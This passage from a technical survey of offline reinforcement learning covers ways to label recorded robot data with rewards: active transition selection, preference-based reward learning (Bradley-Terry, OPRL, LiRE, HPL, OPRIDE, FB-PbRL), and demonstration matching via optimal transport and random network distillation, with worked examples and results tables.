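The product is largest for transitions that are both uncertain and likely to lead to a target. Mixing in the visit frequencies keeps poor early value estimates from excluding large parts of the data.

The score is approximate and can disagree with the exact calculation. If $\rho$ equals the visit shares in the example, the scores are 0.13 for A, 0.015 for B and 0.05 for C, so SURE labels A instead of C. Reachability also differs slightly from the quantity in the bound, because it rates how well a transition leads to valuable places, not how often the best policy visits it. A maze cell just beyond the goal may score highly even though no good route passes through it.

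### Tests of SURE

In small artificial linear MDPs, where the theory's assumptions hold exactly, the shortcut caused no measurable loss. With 48 states and 4,096 transitions, both SURE and the exact calculation needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return achievable with all the labels, while choosing transitions uniformly at random required 132. These figures come from 30 runs.

The other four domains were TwoRooms, two D4RL mazes and HalfCheetah, with 50 trials each. IQL trained the policies, on features learned from the data. The table shows the percentage of distinct states that needed a label to reach 95% of the full-label return:

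| Selection rule | Medium maze | Large maze | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Reachability alone | 1.46 | 2.51 | 4.10 |
| Uncertainty alone | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.49 |
| Information-directed choice | 0.32 | 0.64 | 6.18 |
| Guided | 1.74 | 3.28 | 6.64 |
| Uniform | 2.25 | 2.88 | 7.06 |

In TwoRooms, SURE needed labels for 3.17% of transitions. In the large maze, which has about 4 million transitions, it needed 0.15%, or roughly 6,000 labels, compared with 115,000 for uniform choice. Information-directed choice, an existing method adapted to offline data, picks the labels that best separate the returns of promising policies. It came fairly close to SURE in the mazes but did little better than uniform choice on HalfCheetah.

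On HalfCheetah, most of SURE's advantage over uniform choice appears at return targets above 80% of the full-label return. To reach 80%, SURE needed 0.30% of the labels and uniform choice needed 0.36%. The recorded behaviour may account for much of that 80%, but the experiments include no run with zero rewards to check this. In the large maze, SURE already had a large advantage at 80%, needing 0.06% of the labels while uniform choice needed 2.38%.

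SURE also needed fewer labels than uniform choice with other offline algorithms. These runs measured the labels needed to reach 90% of each algorithm's own full-label return, so the figures are not comparable with those for 95%. With TD3+BC, SURE needed 0.14% of the labels on the medium maze and uniform choice needed 1.92%; on HalfCheetah they needed 0.52% and 2.36%. With CQL, the figures were 0.16% and 2.00% on the maze, and 0.55% and 2.44% on HalfCheetah. The researchers replaced IQL throughout the selection process as well as in the final training, so SURE evidently does not depend on IQL's value estimates. They did not test the other selection rules with these algorithms.

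### What the labels would cost in practice

All these labels were exact values from the benchmarks' reward functions. The theory allows for random noise in the labels. But a person who consistently misjudges a certain kind of grasp would bias the reward model, and the uncertainty term would still shrink as more labels were added.

People also label isolated transitions less efficiently than whole episodes. With reward sketching, an annotator can label an episode in one pass, but labeling scattered frames may require watching some of the surrounding video for each one. If a scattered label takes 20 times as long, SURE's saving of about 19 to 1 in the large maze disappears. Selecting short clips might suit human annotators better, but the experiments did not test this.

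Repeated retraining also takes computation and time. Reaching 6,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 93 rounds, each with a new policy and critic, and the annotators have to wait between rounds. In the large maze, SURE reached 90% of the full-label return with about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform choice, but it used about 20 times as much computation. The extra computation is worthwhile if each label requires a laboratory experiment, but not if a sensor can supply labels cheaply.

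The user also has to decide when to stop labelling. The experimenters knew the return achieved with full labels and could see when a policy reached 95% of it, but someone with an unlabelled log can't make that comparison. The user can check the model's remaining uncertainty at every round, but it is a weak guide to the return if the features are poor or the data never show how to do the task well.

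## Learning a reward from human comparisons of recorded behaviour

People find it hard to give a single frame a numerical score, but most can watch two short clips of a robot and tell which went better. A comparison covers two clips of perhaps 25 or 50 steps each, but it gives little information because it doesn't show how much better one clip was or which steps made it better.

### The Bradley-Terry model

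Most methods connect comparisons to rewards through a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A segment $\sigma$ is a run of consecutive recorded steps, and $R(\sigma)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ is the sum of its predicted rewards. The model gives the probability that a person prefers segment $\sigma_1$ to segment $\sigma_2$ as

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{\exp R(\sigma_1)}{\exp R(\sigma_1)+\exp R(\sigma_2)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(R(\sigma_1)-R(\sigma_2))\big)} .$$

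Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average cross-entropy loss over the labelled pairs,

$$\mathcal L=-(1-l)\log P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)-l\,\log P(\sigma_2\succ\sigma_1),$$

where $l$ is 0 if the person preferred the first segment, 1 if they preferred the second, and 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the predicted returns are 2 for the first segment and 1 for the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.73$. If they do prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.73=0.31$. If they prefer the second, the loss is $-\log 0.27=1.31$.

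Only the difference between the two returns matters. If every step's reward rises by a constant $c$ and both segments have $H$ steps, both returns rise by $cH$, and the factor $\exp(cH)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(R(\sigma_1)+cH)}{\exp(R(\sigma_1)+cH)+\exp(R(\sigma_2)+cH)}=P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2).$$

Comparisons between segments of equal length do not determine the reward's offset, although the offset can matter to offline learning when episodes end at different times. If two 25-step segments have returns of 2 and 1, adding 10 to every step changes the returns to 252 and 251, but the probability that the first is preferred is still 0.73. When the lengths differ, the constant no longer cancels. If the first segment has 25 steps and the second has 20, adding 0.1 to every step increases the difference in returns from 1 to 1.5 and raises the probability to 0.82. Such comparisons would help determine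 the offset only if people judged clips by their total reward and not by their average quality.

The scale of the rewards does affect the fit. Doubling all rewards raises the probability in the example from 0.73 to 0.88. But if the model already ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all rewards always lowers the loss further. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) notes that implementations commonly bound each predicted reward between −1 and 1 with a tanh function.

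### Choosing clips from the log

Earlier preference methods generated new behaviour to show people, which required a simulator or a running robot. Shin and colleagues instead take the clips from the log. Their method, Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), works as follows:

1. A person compares a few random pairs of recorded segments, and a first set of reward models trains on the answers.
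2. The algorithm draws many candidate pairs from the log and estimates how informative an answer to each would be.
3. The person compares the most informative pair, and the reward models train again with the new answer. This step and the previous one repeat for a set number of rounds.
4. The average or single reward model labels the whole log, and an offline algorithm trains a policy.

Step 2 requires several predictions for each pair. These can come from an ensemble of seven networks trained from different random starting weights, or from one network that repeats the prediction 30 times, each time with random units in its last layer switched off (dropout).

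Shin and colleagues tested two ways to score a query from these predictions. Disagreement is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of predictions that favour the first segment. Information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For example, one pair of networks might give the first segment probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and another pair might give 0.55 and 0.45. Disagreement is 0.25 for both pairs, but information gain is 0.49 for the first and 0.005 for the second. The second pair's gain is low because both networks predict a near tie, so the answer would hardly show which network is better.

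The table shows scores with AWR as the offline algorithm, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. A script answered the queries by choosing the segment with the higher true return.

| Query rule | maze2d-umaze | maze2d-medium | halfcheetah-random | flow-merge-random | kitchen-complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 78.2 | 71.6 | 96.1 | 110.1 | 79.6 |
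| Ensemble, disagreement | 93.5 | 86.4 | 113.7 | 89.0 | 105.0 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 89.2 | 71.0 | 100.6 | 92.1 | 158.8 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 88.0 | 52.6 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 48.5 |
| Dropout, information gain | 61.3 | 44.4 | 91.7 | 84.2 | 65.4 |

The mazes needed only 10 to 15 comparisons. HalfCheetah, whose state has 17 dimensions compared with 4 in the mazes, started with 50 and added 10 per round for 15 rounds, for a total of 200. Shin and colleagues write that ensemble disagreement beat random queries on all five tasks, but in their own results random queries scored higher on the traffic task, flow-merge. Each score is an average of only three runs.

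The best query rule also depends on the offline algorithm. With CQL, ensemble disagreement did worse than random queries in both mazes, scoring 54.8 against 87.0 in the smaller one and 33.1 against 41.1 in the larger one. Predicting comparisons more accurately also did not always lead to a better policy. After ten rounds in the medium maze, the models trained on information-gain queries predicted 82% of held-out comparisons correctly and those trained on random queries predicted 69%, but the resulting AWR policies scored almost the same.

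OPRL can also produce behaviour that no single recording shows in full. In an open maze, the log contained only runs between random points, none of which completed an orbit. One author compared clips and preferred counter-clockwise movement, and the resulting policy circled the maze indefinitely. Because the state includes velocity as well as position, the reward model can learn to assign higher reward to moving up on the right-hand side, left along the top, and so on. A policy that picks the best recorded movement at each place then completes the circuit.

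A second test used 1,000 random recordings of a cart with a hinged pole, each 200 steps long. The pole stayed upright and the cart stayed in view for an average of 23 steps in the recordings and 111 steps under the learned policy. When the aim was to spin the pole counter-clockwise, the average was 72 steps in the recordings and 190 under the learned policy. Both aims used the same recordings, and only the comparisons changed.

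### Assigning credit to individual steps

In the worked example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the preferred segment's return is $-(1-0.73)=-0.27$. Since the return is an unweighted sum of the step rewards, every step's reward gets that same gradient, whether the robot was closing its gripper or waiting. The network can separate useful steps from idle ones only because idle steps also appear in rejected segments, where training pushes their rewards down. With few comparisons, it may still separate them poorly.

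In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined predicted rewards on robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. In the box-closing task, the predicted rewards within a segment were almost flat. In the peg-unplugging task, more than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05, but most predictions were about 0.4 to 0.5. A flat reward survives mainly because the loss depends on the segment's total reward, not on how that total is divided among the steps. Gao, Shi and colleagues instead argue that the loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one has the higher predicted return. That is too strong, since the gradient is still 0.27 when the returns differ by 1 and falls to 0.007 only when they differ by 5.

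The Preference Transformer (2023) replaces the plain sum of rewards with a weighted sum, $\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$. A transformer computes each reward $\hat r_t$ from the steps so far and each weight $w_t$ from the whole segment. The weights let a few steps dominate the total, but the network has to learn both the weights and the rewards from the same one-bit answers.

The Preference Transformer's results vary widely. On hopper-medium-replay, with human labels, the published scores are 11.6 for the plain Bradley-Terry model and 84.5 for the Preference Transformer. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) reimplemented both in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and got 64.3 and 77.4, a much smaller gap. They report that choices such as how to normalise the reward can affect performance considerably. With 500 scripted comparisons on eight Meta-World tasks,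 Choi and colleagues got average success rates of about 40% for the plain model and 41% for the Preference Transformer, which did much better at pulling a lever and much worse at sweeping.

### Rewards that depend on what happened next

People often judge an action by its outcome, even when the outcome was due to luck. Gao, Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action with a neutral result and a gamble that ends well 10% of the time and badly 90%. In their four labelled comparisons, three clips show winning gambles and two show losing ones. A reward model can fit all four labels by crediting the winning state, the decision to gamble, or both. Over 500 training runs, the plain reward model predicted every label correctly but rated gambling above the safe action in almost half of the runs.

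Their method, hindsight preference learning (HPL), makes a step's reward depend on the next $k$ steps as well:

1. An autoencoder trains on the unlabelled log to compress the steps that follow a state and action into a short vector $z$. It also learns how likely each $z$ is after that state and action.
2. The reward model $r(s,a,z)$ trains on the comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
3. To label a recorded step, HPL draws $N$ possible futures and averages over them, $\hat r(s,a)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r(s,a,z_i)$.

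If a gamble wins 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its average reward is $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-1)=-0.8$, below a safe action's reward of 0. The unlabelled log corrects the estimate of this average because gambles lose as often in the log as they do in reality. In the 500 runs, HPL consistently rated the safe action higher than the gamble.

A drawback of the average is that it reflects both chance and what the behaviour policy did after the action. If the people operating a robot arm usually dropped the banana after a good grasp, HPL would give the grasp a low reward, even though a better policy could have completed the task.

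### Ranked lists

Choi and colleagues get more information from each answer by ranking segments. Their method, Listwise Reward Estimation (LiRE), inserts each new segment into a ranked list by binary search. The person compares it with a segment in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the better or worse half, and so on until its place is clear. Inserting a segment into a list with seven ranks takes at most three comparisons.

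LiRE trains on every pair of segments in the finished list. With 100 comparisons per list, it ranks about 47 segments and gets about 11 training pairs per comparison, compared with one for independent pairs. If the order is A, B, C from worst to best, the reward model must rank B above A and C above B, so the return gap between C and A must exceed the gap between C and B. Separate comparisons of unrelated segments provide no such information about preference strength.

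LiRE also replaces the exponential of the return in the Bradley-Terry formula with the return itself, giving $P=R(\sigma_1)/(R(\sigma_1)+R(\sigma_2))$, and keeps rewards positive. Returns of 2 and 1 then give a probability of 0.67, while 20 and 19 give 0.51. Under the usual formula, both pairs give 0.73. A given level of preference now corresponds to a ratio of returns instead of a difference, so the learned returns of good segments are further apart. Multiplying all rewards by a constant no longer affects the probabilities, but adding a constant now does. The offset of the learned rewards therefore comes from the choice of formula, and people's answers provide no separate evidence for it.

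The table shows success rates (%) with 500 scripted comparisons and IQL:

| Task | Pairs, exponential | Lists, exponential | Pairs, linear | Lists, linear (LiRE) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close box | 10.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 51.5 | 93.4 |
| Turn dial | 50.2 | 65.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 75.4 |
| Pull lever | 50.5 | 57.9 | 70.2 | 95.7 | 98.5 |

Lists and the linear formula each helped, and the box-closing task required both. Across all eight tasks, LiRE averaged 75% success, compared with 86% using the true reward. OPRL did better than LiRE on the sweeping task, with 94% success against 78%.

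Ranking assumes that preferences are consistent. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no list can represent those preferences. A single wrong answer can also misplace a segment relative to many others. But when Choi and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels on the lever task, LiRE still beat training on ordinary pairs with correct labels and the same linear formula. The procedure is harder to divide among annotators because each comparison depends on the previous answer.

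### Weights from a demonstration

Search-based preference weighting (SPW), the method of Gao, Shi and colleagues, takes its step weights from a demonstration instead of learning them. For each step in a labelled segment, it finds the distance $d_t$ to the most similar state-action pair in the demonstration and sets

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-d_j/\tau)} .$$

The weighted sum $\sum_t w_t\,r(s_t,a_t)$ replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula. With $\tau=0.7$, the best setting tested, three steps at distances of 0.2, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.72, 0.23 and 0.05, so most of the training signal goes to the step that most resembles the expert. A very large $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal.

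With one demonstration and 200 scripted comparisons, SPW averaged 69% success over eight Meta-World tasks. LiRE averaged 56%, OPRL 50%, the plain model 42% and the Preference Transformer 39%. These four methods had no demonstration, so it is fairer to compare SPW with methods that use both demonstrations and comparisons. The best of those, D-REX, averaged 45%. It adds artificial comparisons in which the demonstration is always preferred to ordinary recordings. Cloning the single demonstration gave low success rates on most tasks.

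However, a step can resemble an expert's without being important to the person's choice. Suppose an arm approaches the box perfectly and then drops the lid. If the person rejects that clip, SPW gives the approach the largest weights, so training lowers the reward for the best part of the clip. Comparisons in which the preferred clips contain the same approach have to offset this. Combining SPW with LiRE also gave worse results than using either method alone.

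### Over-optimisation with few comparisons

Many different reward functions can fit ten comparisons perfectly. Over-optimisation occurs when a policy exploits overestimates in the fitted reward, so that its predicted return rises but its true performance does not. Some researchers avoid asking for new labels. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, reuses comparisons from other tasks, but then learns the new task online.

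*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ten comparisons per task. The table combines its results for four Meta-World tasks. All methods used IQL.

| Task | Zero reward | Negated reward | OPRL | Preference Transformer | Information-directed queries | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| push | 57.5 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| push-wall | 81.9 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
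| soccer | 33.3 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 44.3 | 45.4 |
| sweep | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

On three of the four tasks, OPRL and the Preference Transformer did worse than zero rewards, so a poorly learned reward can be worse than none. The table also weakens the case for OPRIDE, which did much better than OPRL on pushing but hardly better than zero rewards. OPRIDE clearly did better than zero rewards on sweeping and on pushing a coffee mug, where it scored 59.4 and zero rewards scored 7.6.

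OPRIDE chooses comparisons by their effect on values. It trains several reward models, then a value function $V_i$ for each, and looks for the pair of recorded trajectories $\tau_1,\tau_2$ that maximises

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big| .$$

Suppose one value function gives the two trajectories 10 and 4, and another gives them 5 and 9. The functions differ by 5 on the first trajectory and −5 on the second, so the expression equals $|5-(-5)|=10$, and the person's answer will favour one function over the other. If the second function gave 6 and 0 instead, the expression would be zero, because the functions would differ only by a constant, which a comparison cannot reveal. Using values directs the questions towards decisions that affect the return, whereas using disagreement between reward models can waste questions on states that no good policy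 visits.

The other half of OPRIDE limits over-optimisation by lowering the discount factor where the Q-values of the different models vary most. For a reward of 0.5 and a next-state value of 50, the training target is 50.0 with $\gamma=0.99$ and 35.5 with $\gamma=0.7$, so the uncertain future value contributes less to the target. This is pessimistic only if values are positive, as they are with OPRIDE's assumed rewards between 0 and 1. With negative rewards, a smaller discount factor would raise the target.

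In an ablation across seven tasks, the Preference Transformer averaged 46. With the adjusted discount factor, random queries averaged 58, disagreement queries 57, and OPRIDE's queries 83. Choosing the right comparisons thus contributed more than adjusting the discount factor. The pessimistic reward penalty from PDS brought almost no gain, with an average of 47.

Yang, Hu and colleagues also bound how much return an idealised version of the method loses. The bound has one term that shrinks as the unlabelled log grows and another that shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of comparisons. Halving the second term therefore takes four times as many comparisons, however large the log is.

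### Searching a pretrained representation

A reward model with fewer free parameters has less room to fit ten or a few hundred answers in the wrong way. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, reduce the search to a single vector. Their method, FB-PbRL, starts with forward-backward pretraining, which needs no rewards. It trains a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each vector $z$, together with two networks $F$ and $B$ such that

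$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a;s',a')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a').$$

Here $M$ is the discounted number of future visits that $\pi_z$ makes to $(s',a')$ after starting with $(s,a)$, relative to how common that pair is in the log. Multiplying visits by rewards and summing gives a Q-value. For any reward $r$, setting $z=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[B(s,a)\,r(s,a)]$ therefore gives

$$Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z)^\top z ,$$

and $\pi_z$ is the policy for that reward. After pretraining, specifying a task means choosing $z$.

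FB-PbRL chooses it from comparisons. Let $b^+$ and $b^-$ be the averages of $B$ over the preferred and rejected segments. With $F$ and $B$ frozen, the search minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z^\top b^+)}{\exp(z^\top b^+)+\exp(z^\top b^-)} .$$

The vector $z$ has at most a few hundred entries, and this loss is convex in $z$, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A second stage adjusts $F$, $B$ and $z$ together, because the pretrained representation may describe the task poorly.

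The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward $z^\top B(s,a)$ averaged over the segment. The derivation by Yang, Hsu and colleagues assumes a linear reward of this form, although they present the method as doing without a reward model. The main change is that the comparisons no longer have to train a whole network. In practice, the method also scales the vectors to unit length, which bounds the reward and keeps the scores of two segments within 2 of each other.

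The tests used 2,000 scripted comparisons and logs from an exploration policy that had no task in mind. Each figure is an average over four tasks, with a maximum possible return of 1,000:

| Domain | DPPO | OPPO | OPRL | LiRE | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 251 | 276 | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 247 | 254 | 233 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 569 | 631 | 379 | 663 | 847 |
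| Point mass | 16 | 24 | 337 | 102 | 69 | 571 |

Much of the improvement comes from pretraining. A control that fine-tuned the same pretrained networks with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward averaged 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped. On Cheetah and Walker, that accounts for more than two thirds of FB-PbRL's lead over OPRL.

FB-PbRL also worked with few labels, and cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered its Quadruped score by only about 10%. But it could not make up for missing data. The log contained few visits to one corner of the point-mass arena, and the policy meant to reach that corner scored 6.

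### Learning without a reward model

Other methods use the comparisons to train the policy or the critic directly. OPPO (2023) encodes recorded behaviour as vectors and trains a policy to reproduce the behaviour a given vector describes. It then uses the comparisons to find a vector close to preferred segments and far from rejected ones. DPPO (2023) trains a policy to match preferred segments more closely than rejected ones.

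Inverse preference learning (IPL) rearranges the Bellman equation to express the reward through values,

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')],$$

and puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The preference loss then trains $Q$ itself.

The argument for these methods is that they have no separate reward model whose errors a policy could exploit. They also remove a training stage. But a separate reward model lets the user inspect which recorded steps score highly, find delusions before training a policy, and switch to another offline algorithm without repeating the preference learning. OPPO has a further weakness that probably explains its low scores in the table. Its vectors describe behaviour already in the log, and a log of aimless exploration contains little worth reproducing. The vectors in FB-PbRL instead stand for policies that maximise some reward.

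With scripted labels, learning a reward model has usually worked better than skipping it. In tests by Choi and colleagues with 500 comparisons, the plain Bradley-Terry model averaged 40% success over eight tasks, compared with 24% for IPL and 15% for DPPO. On logs that included expert behaviour, DPPO beat LiRE only at closing a box, with 41% success against 25%.

### Results with human labels

One assumption of the Bradley-Terry model is that preferences depend on summed rewards. A script that prefers the segment with the higher true return satisfies this assumption automatically, so scripted labels can test how efficiently a method recovers a known reward, but not whether people judge clips this way. People may instead look mainly at the outcome, or at a few decisive moments. Gao, Fang and colleagues mention another theory, that people judge how good each action was compared with the best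 available one.

The most informative human data come from a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen. One of its two logs contains only human demonstrations, and the other also contains recordings of a policy cloned from them. The figures below come from two papers that used the same collection of human comparisons, so small differences in the figures mean little.

| Method | Human log | Cloned log |
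|---|---|---|
| True reward, IQL | 78.5 | 83.4 |
| Imitating the preferred segments | 36.4 | 31.1 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Preference Transformer | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| IPL | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| LiRE | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| HPL | 70.9 | 33.1 |
| DPPO | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| FB-PbRL | 70.2 | 89.0 |

The ranking differs sharply from the one with scripted labels. LiRE, which was strong on Meta-World, fails here. Yang, Hsu and colleagues attribute this to LiRE needing the same segments to appear in many comparisons, which an existing set of labels may not provide. DPPO performs almost as well as training with the true reward, probably because the log already contains skilled behaviour worth staying close to. Plain imitation of the preferred segments also beats the ordinary reward model. HPL's advantage over imitation is large on the human log but negligible on the cloned one.

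HPL also did well with human labels on locomotion. On hopper-medium-expert it scored 104.0, compared with 86.3 for the plain model and 107.4 for the true reward. But on walker-medium-replay the plain model scored 69.5 and HPL 64.1, and the comparison includes no run with zero rewards.

One of the LiRE researchers answered 200 questions for each method on a task that involves pressing a button from above. The success rate was 38% with ordinary pairs, 78% with lists, and 91% with lists and the linear formula. Yang, Hsu and colleagues later used human labels from the same source and measured success rates of 70% for LiRE, 71% for FB-PbRL and 50% for DPPO.

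SPW trained on 200 human answers closed the box in 56% of trials, compared with 19% for the Preference Transformer. SPW's success rate with scripted answers was 41%. However, people compared clips from policies of different skill levels, while the script compared random segments. Larger differences in quality make the right answer easier to give, so the higher figure doesn't show that people are better labellers. OPRIDE's main text does not specify whether people or a script answered its ten questions.

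Of these human tests, only the one by Shin and colleagues reports results for each of several people. Six participants each compared 100 random pairs of clips from the medium maze, and the researchers trained reward models on 15 of those answers. The policies averaged 119.8 when the answers were chosen at random and 117.3 when they were chosen by ensemble disagreement, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 34.5 for zero rewards. Untrained people can evidently supply useful comparisons for this task. Active selection gave no benefit, even after the researchers pooled all 600 answers (122.5 for random choice and 122.6 for disagreement). They suggest that selection needs a much larger pool, such as the full log in their scripted experiments.

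## Scoring recorded behaviour against demonstrations or written instructions

People who compare clips must answer new questions for every task. Sometimes guidance that takes less effort already exists, such as one good recording of the task or a sentence describing it. Either can be used to reward every step in a log, given a way to measure how well each step matches it. SQIL and ORIL also learn from demonstrations, but they start by giving every step of an episode the same label, while the methods below score each step individually.

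### Matching a recording to a demonstration

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from a set of piles into a set of holes at the least total cost. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, use it to label logs. Their method, optimal transport reward labelling (OTR), treats a recorded episode of $T$ states as $T$ piles of size $1/T$ and a demonstration of $T'$ states as $T'$ holes of size $1/T'$. Moving one unit from recorded state $s_t$ to demonstration state $e_{t'}$ costs $c(s_t,e_{t'})$, which is larger the less the two states resemble each other. OTR finds the cheapest plan,

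$$\mu^*=\arg\min_{\mu\ge 0}\sum_{t,t'}c(s_t,e_{t'})\,\mu_{t,t'}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t'}\mu_{t,t'}=\frac1T,\quad \sum_{t}\mu_{t,t'}=\frac1{T'},$$

and gives each step minus its own share of the cost:

$$r(s_t)=-\sum_{t'}c(s_t,e_{t'})\,\mu^*_{t,t'} .$$

Suppose a demonstration has two states, the gripper beside the banana and the banana on the stack. In the recording, the arm hovers near the banana throughout. The costs might be:

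| | $e_1$: beside the banana | $e_2$: banana stacked |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $s_2$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each recorded state has a mass of half a unit, and each demonstration state must receive half a unit. Moving $s_1$ to $e_1$ and $s_2$ to $e_2$ has a total transport cost of $0.05+0.40=0.45$. The crossed plan has a cost of $0.45+0.10=0.55$, and any mixture of the two lies in between. The rewards are therefore −0.05 for $s_1$ and −0.40 for $s_2$. If OTR compared each state only with the nearest demonstration state, $s_2$ would have a cost of only 0.2, and an arm that never touched the banana would look nearly expert. The transport plan avoids this because every demonstration state must receive its full half unit from the recorded states.

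An exponential then maps the rewards into a fixed range. For maze tasks the function is $5\exp(T\,r)$, which gives the two steps rewards of 4.52 and 2.25. OTR doesn't train a network, needs only the states of the demonstration, and labels a million transitions in about a minute. If there are several demonstrations, it matches the episode to each one separately and keeps the labels with the highest total.

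### What the transport labels contribute

Luo and colleagues hid the rewards of nine D4RL locomotion datasets, labelled them from one demonstration each, and trained policies with IQL. These are the total scores:

| Method | Total score |
|---|---|
| IQL with true rewards | 692.4 |
| IQL with OTR labels | 685.5 |
| Cloning the best tenth of the episodes | 666.2 |
| IQL with ORIL labels | 588.5 |
| IQL with UDS labels | 494.9 |
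| Cloning all episodes | 466.7 |

OTR performs almost as well as the true rewards, but the set-up favoured it. The demonstration was the episode with the highest true return in each dataset, so the log was certain to contain the demonstrated behaviour, including the actions. Cloning the best tenth of episodes, which relies even more heavily on true returns, comes within 20 points of OTR. The experiments also lack a run with constant rewards. This matters because the exponential makes every OTR label positive, and any positive reward encourages a hopper to stay upright.

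Halfcheetah-medium-expert gives clearer evidence, because the survival-instinct experiments showed that good performance on it depends on a good reward. OTR scored 89.6 there, compared with 55.2 for cloning and 86.7 for training with the true rewards, so OTR's labels do carry information.

It is less clear that this information comes from the transport plan. In one ablation, Luo and colleagues spread every recorded state evenly over the whole demonstration. This plan gives both steps of the banana example the same reward, −0.25. The nine scores still add up to 661, and most of the drop comes from hopper-medium-replay, where the score fell from 84.8 to 69.8. On most of these tasks, average similarity to the demonstration is evidently enough. The choice of offline algorithm also matters. With TD3+BC, the scores totalled 656.9 using OTR's rewards and 692.3 using the true rewards.

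### When similarity misleads

The transport plan ignores the order of the states. Suppose a recording starts with the banana on the stack and ends with the gripper beside it on the table. Both states match the demonstration exactly, so undoing the task earns a perfect score. A state's label also depends on the rest of its episode, a second problem that Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, $s_2$ gets −0.40. If the other state in its episode showed the banana on the stack, the plan would send $s_2$ to $e_1$ and its label would be −0.10. The critic can only learn an average of the two labels.

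The survey describes two remedies, TemporalOT and AILOT. TemporalOT compares short windows of frames and forbids matches between moments too far apart in time, although its tests were online. AILOT works on fixed logs. It learns a representation of states and compares pairs of states a few steps apart, so two states count as similar only if the robot is also heading the same way.

The quality of the rewards depends on the cost function, and raw states are a poor basis for it. OTR uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of two state vectors and ignores their lengths. Balls at (1, 1) and (2, 2) in a maze are therefore at distance zero, although a wall may stand between them. In longer state vectors, the quantities with the largest values dominate the distance, whether or not they matter to the task.

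Scoring by similarity also penalises good solutions that differ from the demonstration. If the demonstrator grasps the banana from the left, a clean grasp from the right may score lower than a fumbled one from the left. No recording can score higher than a copy of the demonstration, even if it finishes the task in half the time. Extra demonstrations help only if the method matches the recording to each one separately, as OTR does. If it pools left-hand and right-hand demonstrations, it must match half of a right-hand recording to left-hand states, so even a perfect attempt scores poorly.

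### Prediction error as a reward

Random network distillation began as a way to make online agents explore, by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar states. Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, turn it around to reward familiarity. Their method, ReLOAD, uses two networks that each take a state and the next state and return a vector. The target network $f$ keeps its random starting weights. The predictor $g$ trains to reproduce the target's outputs, but only on transitions from the demonstration. The reward for a recorded transition is minus the squared prediction error,

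$$r(s,s')=-\|f(s,s')-g(s,s')\|^2 .$$

For a transition like those in the demonstration, the target might return (0.4, 0.1) and the predictor (0.4, 0.2), a squared error of 0.01. For an unfamiliar transition, they might return (−0.6, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.2), a squared error of 0.58. On the locomotion tasks, ReLOAD then computes the reward as $10\exp(5r)$, where $r$ is the negative of the error. This gives 9.5 for the first transition and 0.55 for the second.

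The predictor trains for only 100 updates, and labelling takes less than a minute. A transition gets the same reward in every episode, which removes one of OTR's problems. But the reward doesn't require a recording to cover the whole demonstration, so a robot arm that keeps repeating the opening movement could get close to the full reward at every step.

Chaudhary and Behera offer a theorem to show that errors are larger, on average, over the whole log than over expert behaviour. It assumes that some group of non-expert transitions has an above-expert error, and the proof concludes that non-expert transitions as a whole must too. That doesn't follow. If the expert error is 1, and half the non-expert transitions have an error of 1.5 and half have 0, the non-expert average is 0.75. The case for ReLOAD therefore rests on its experiments, with one demonstration per dataset and IQL as the offline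 algorithm:

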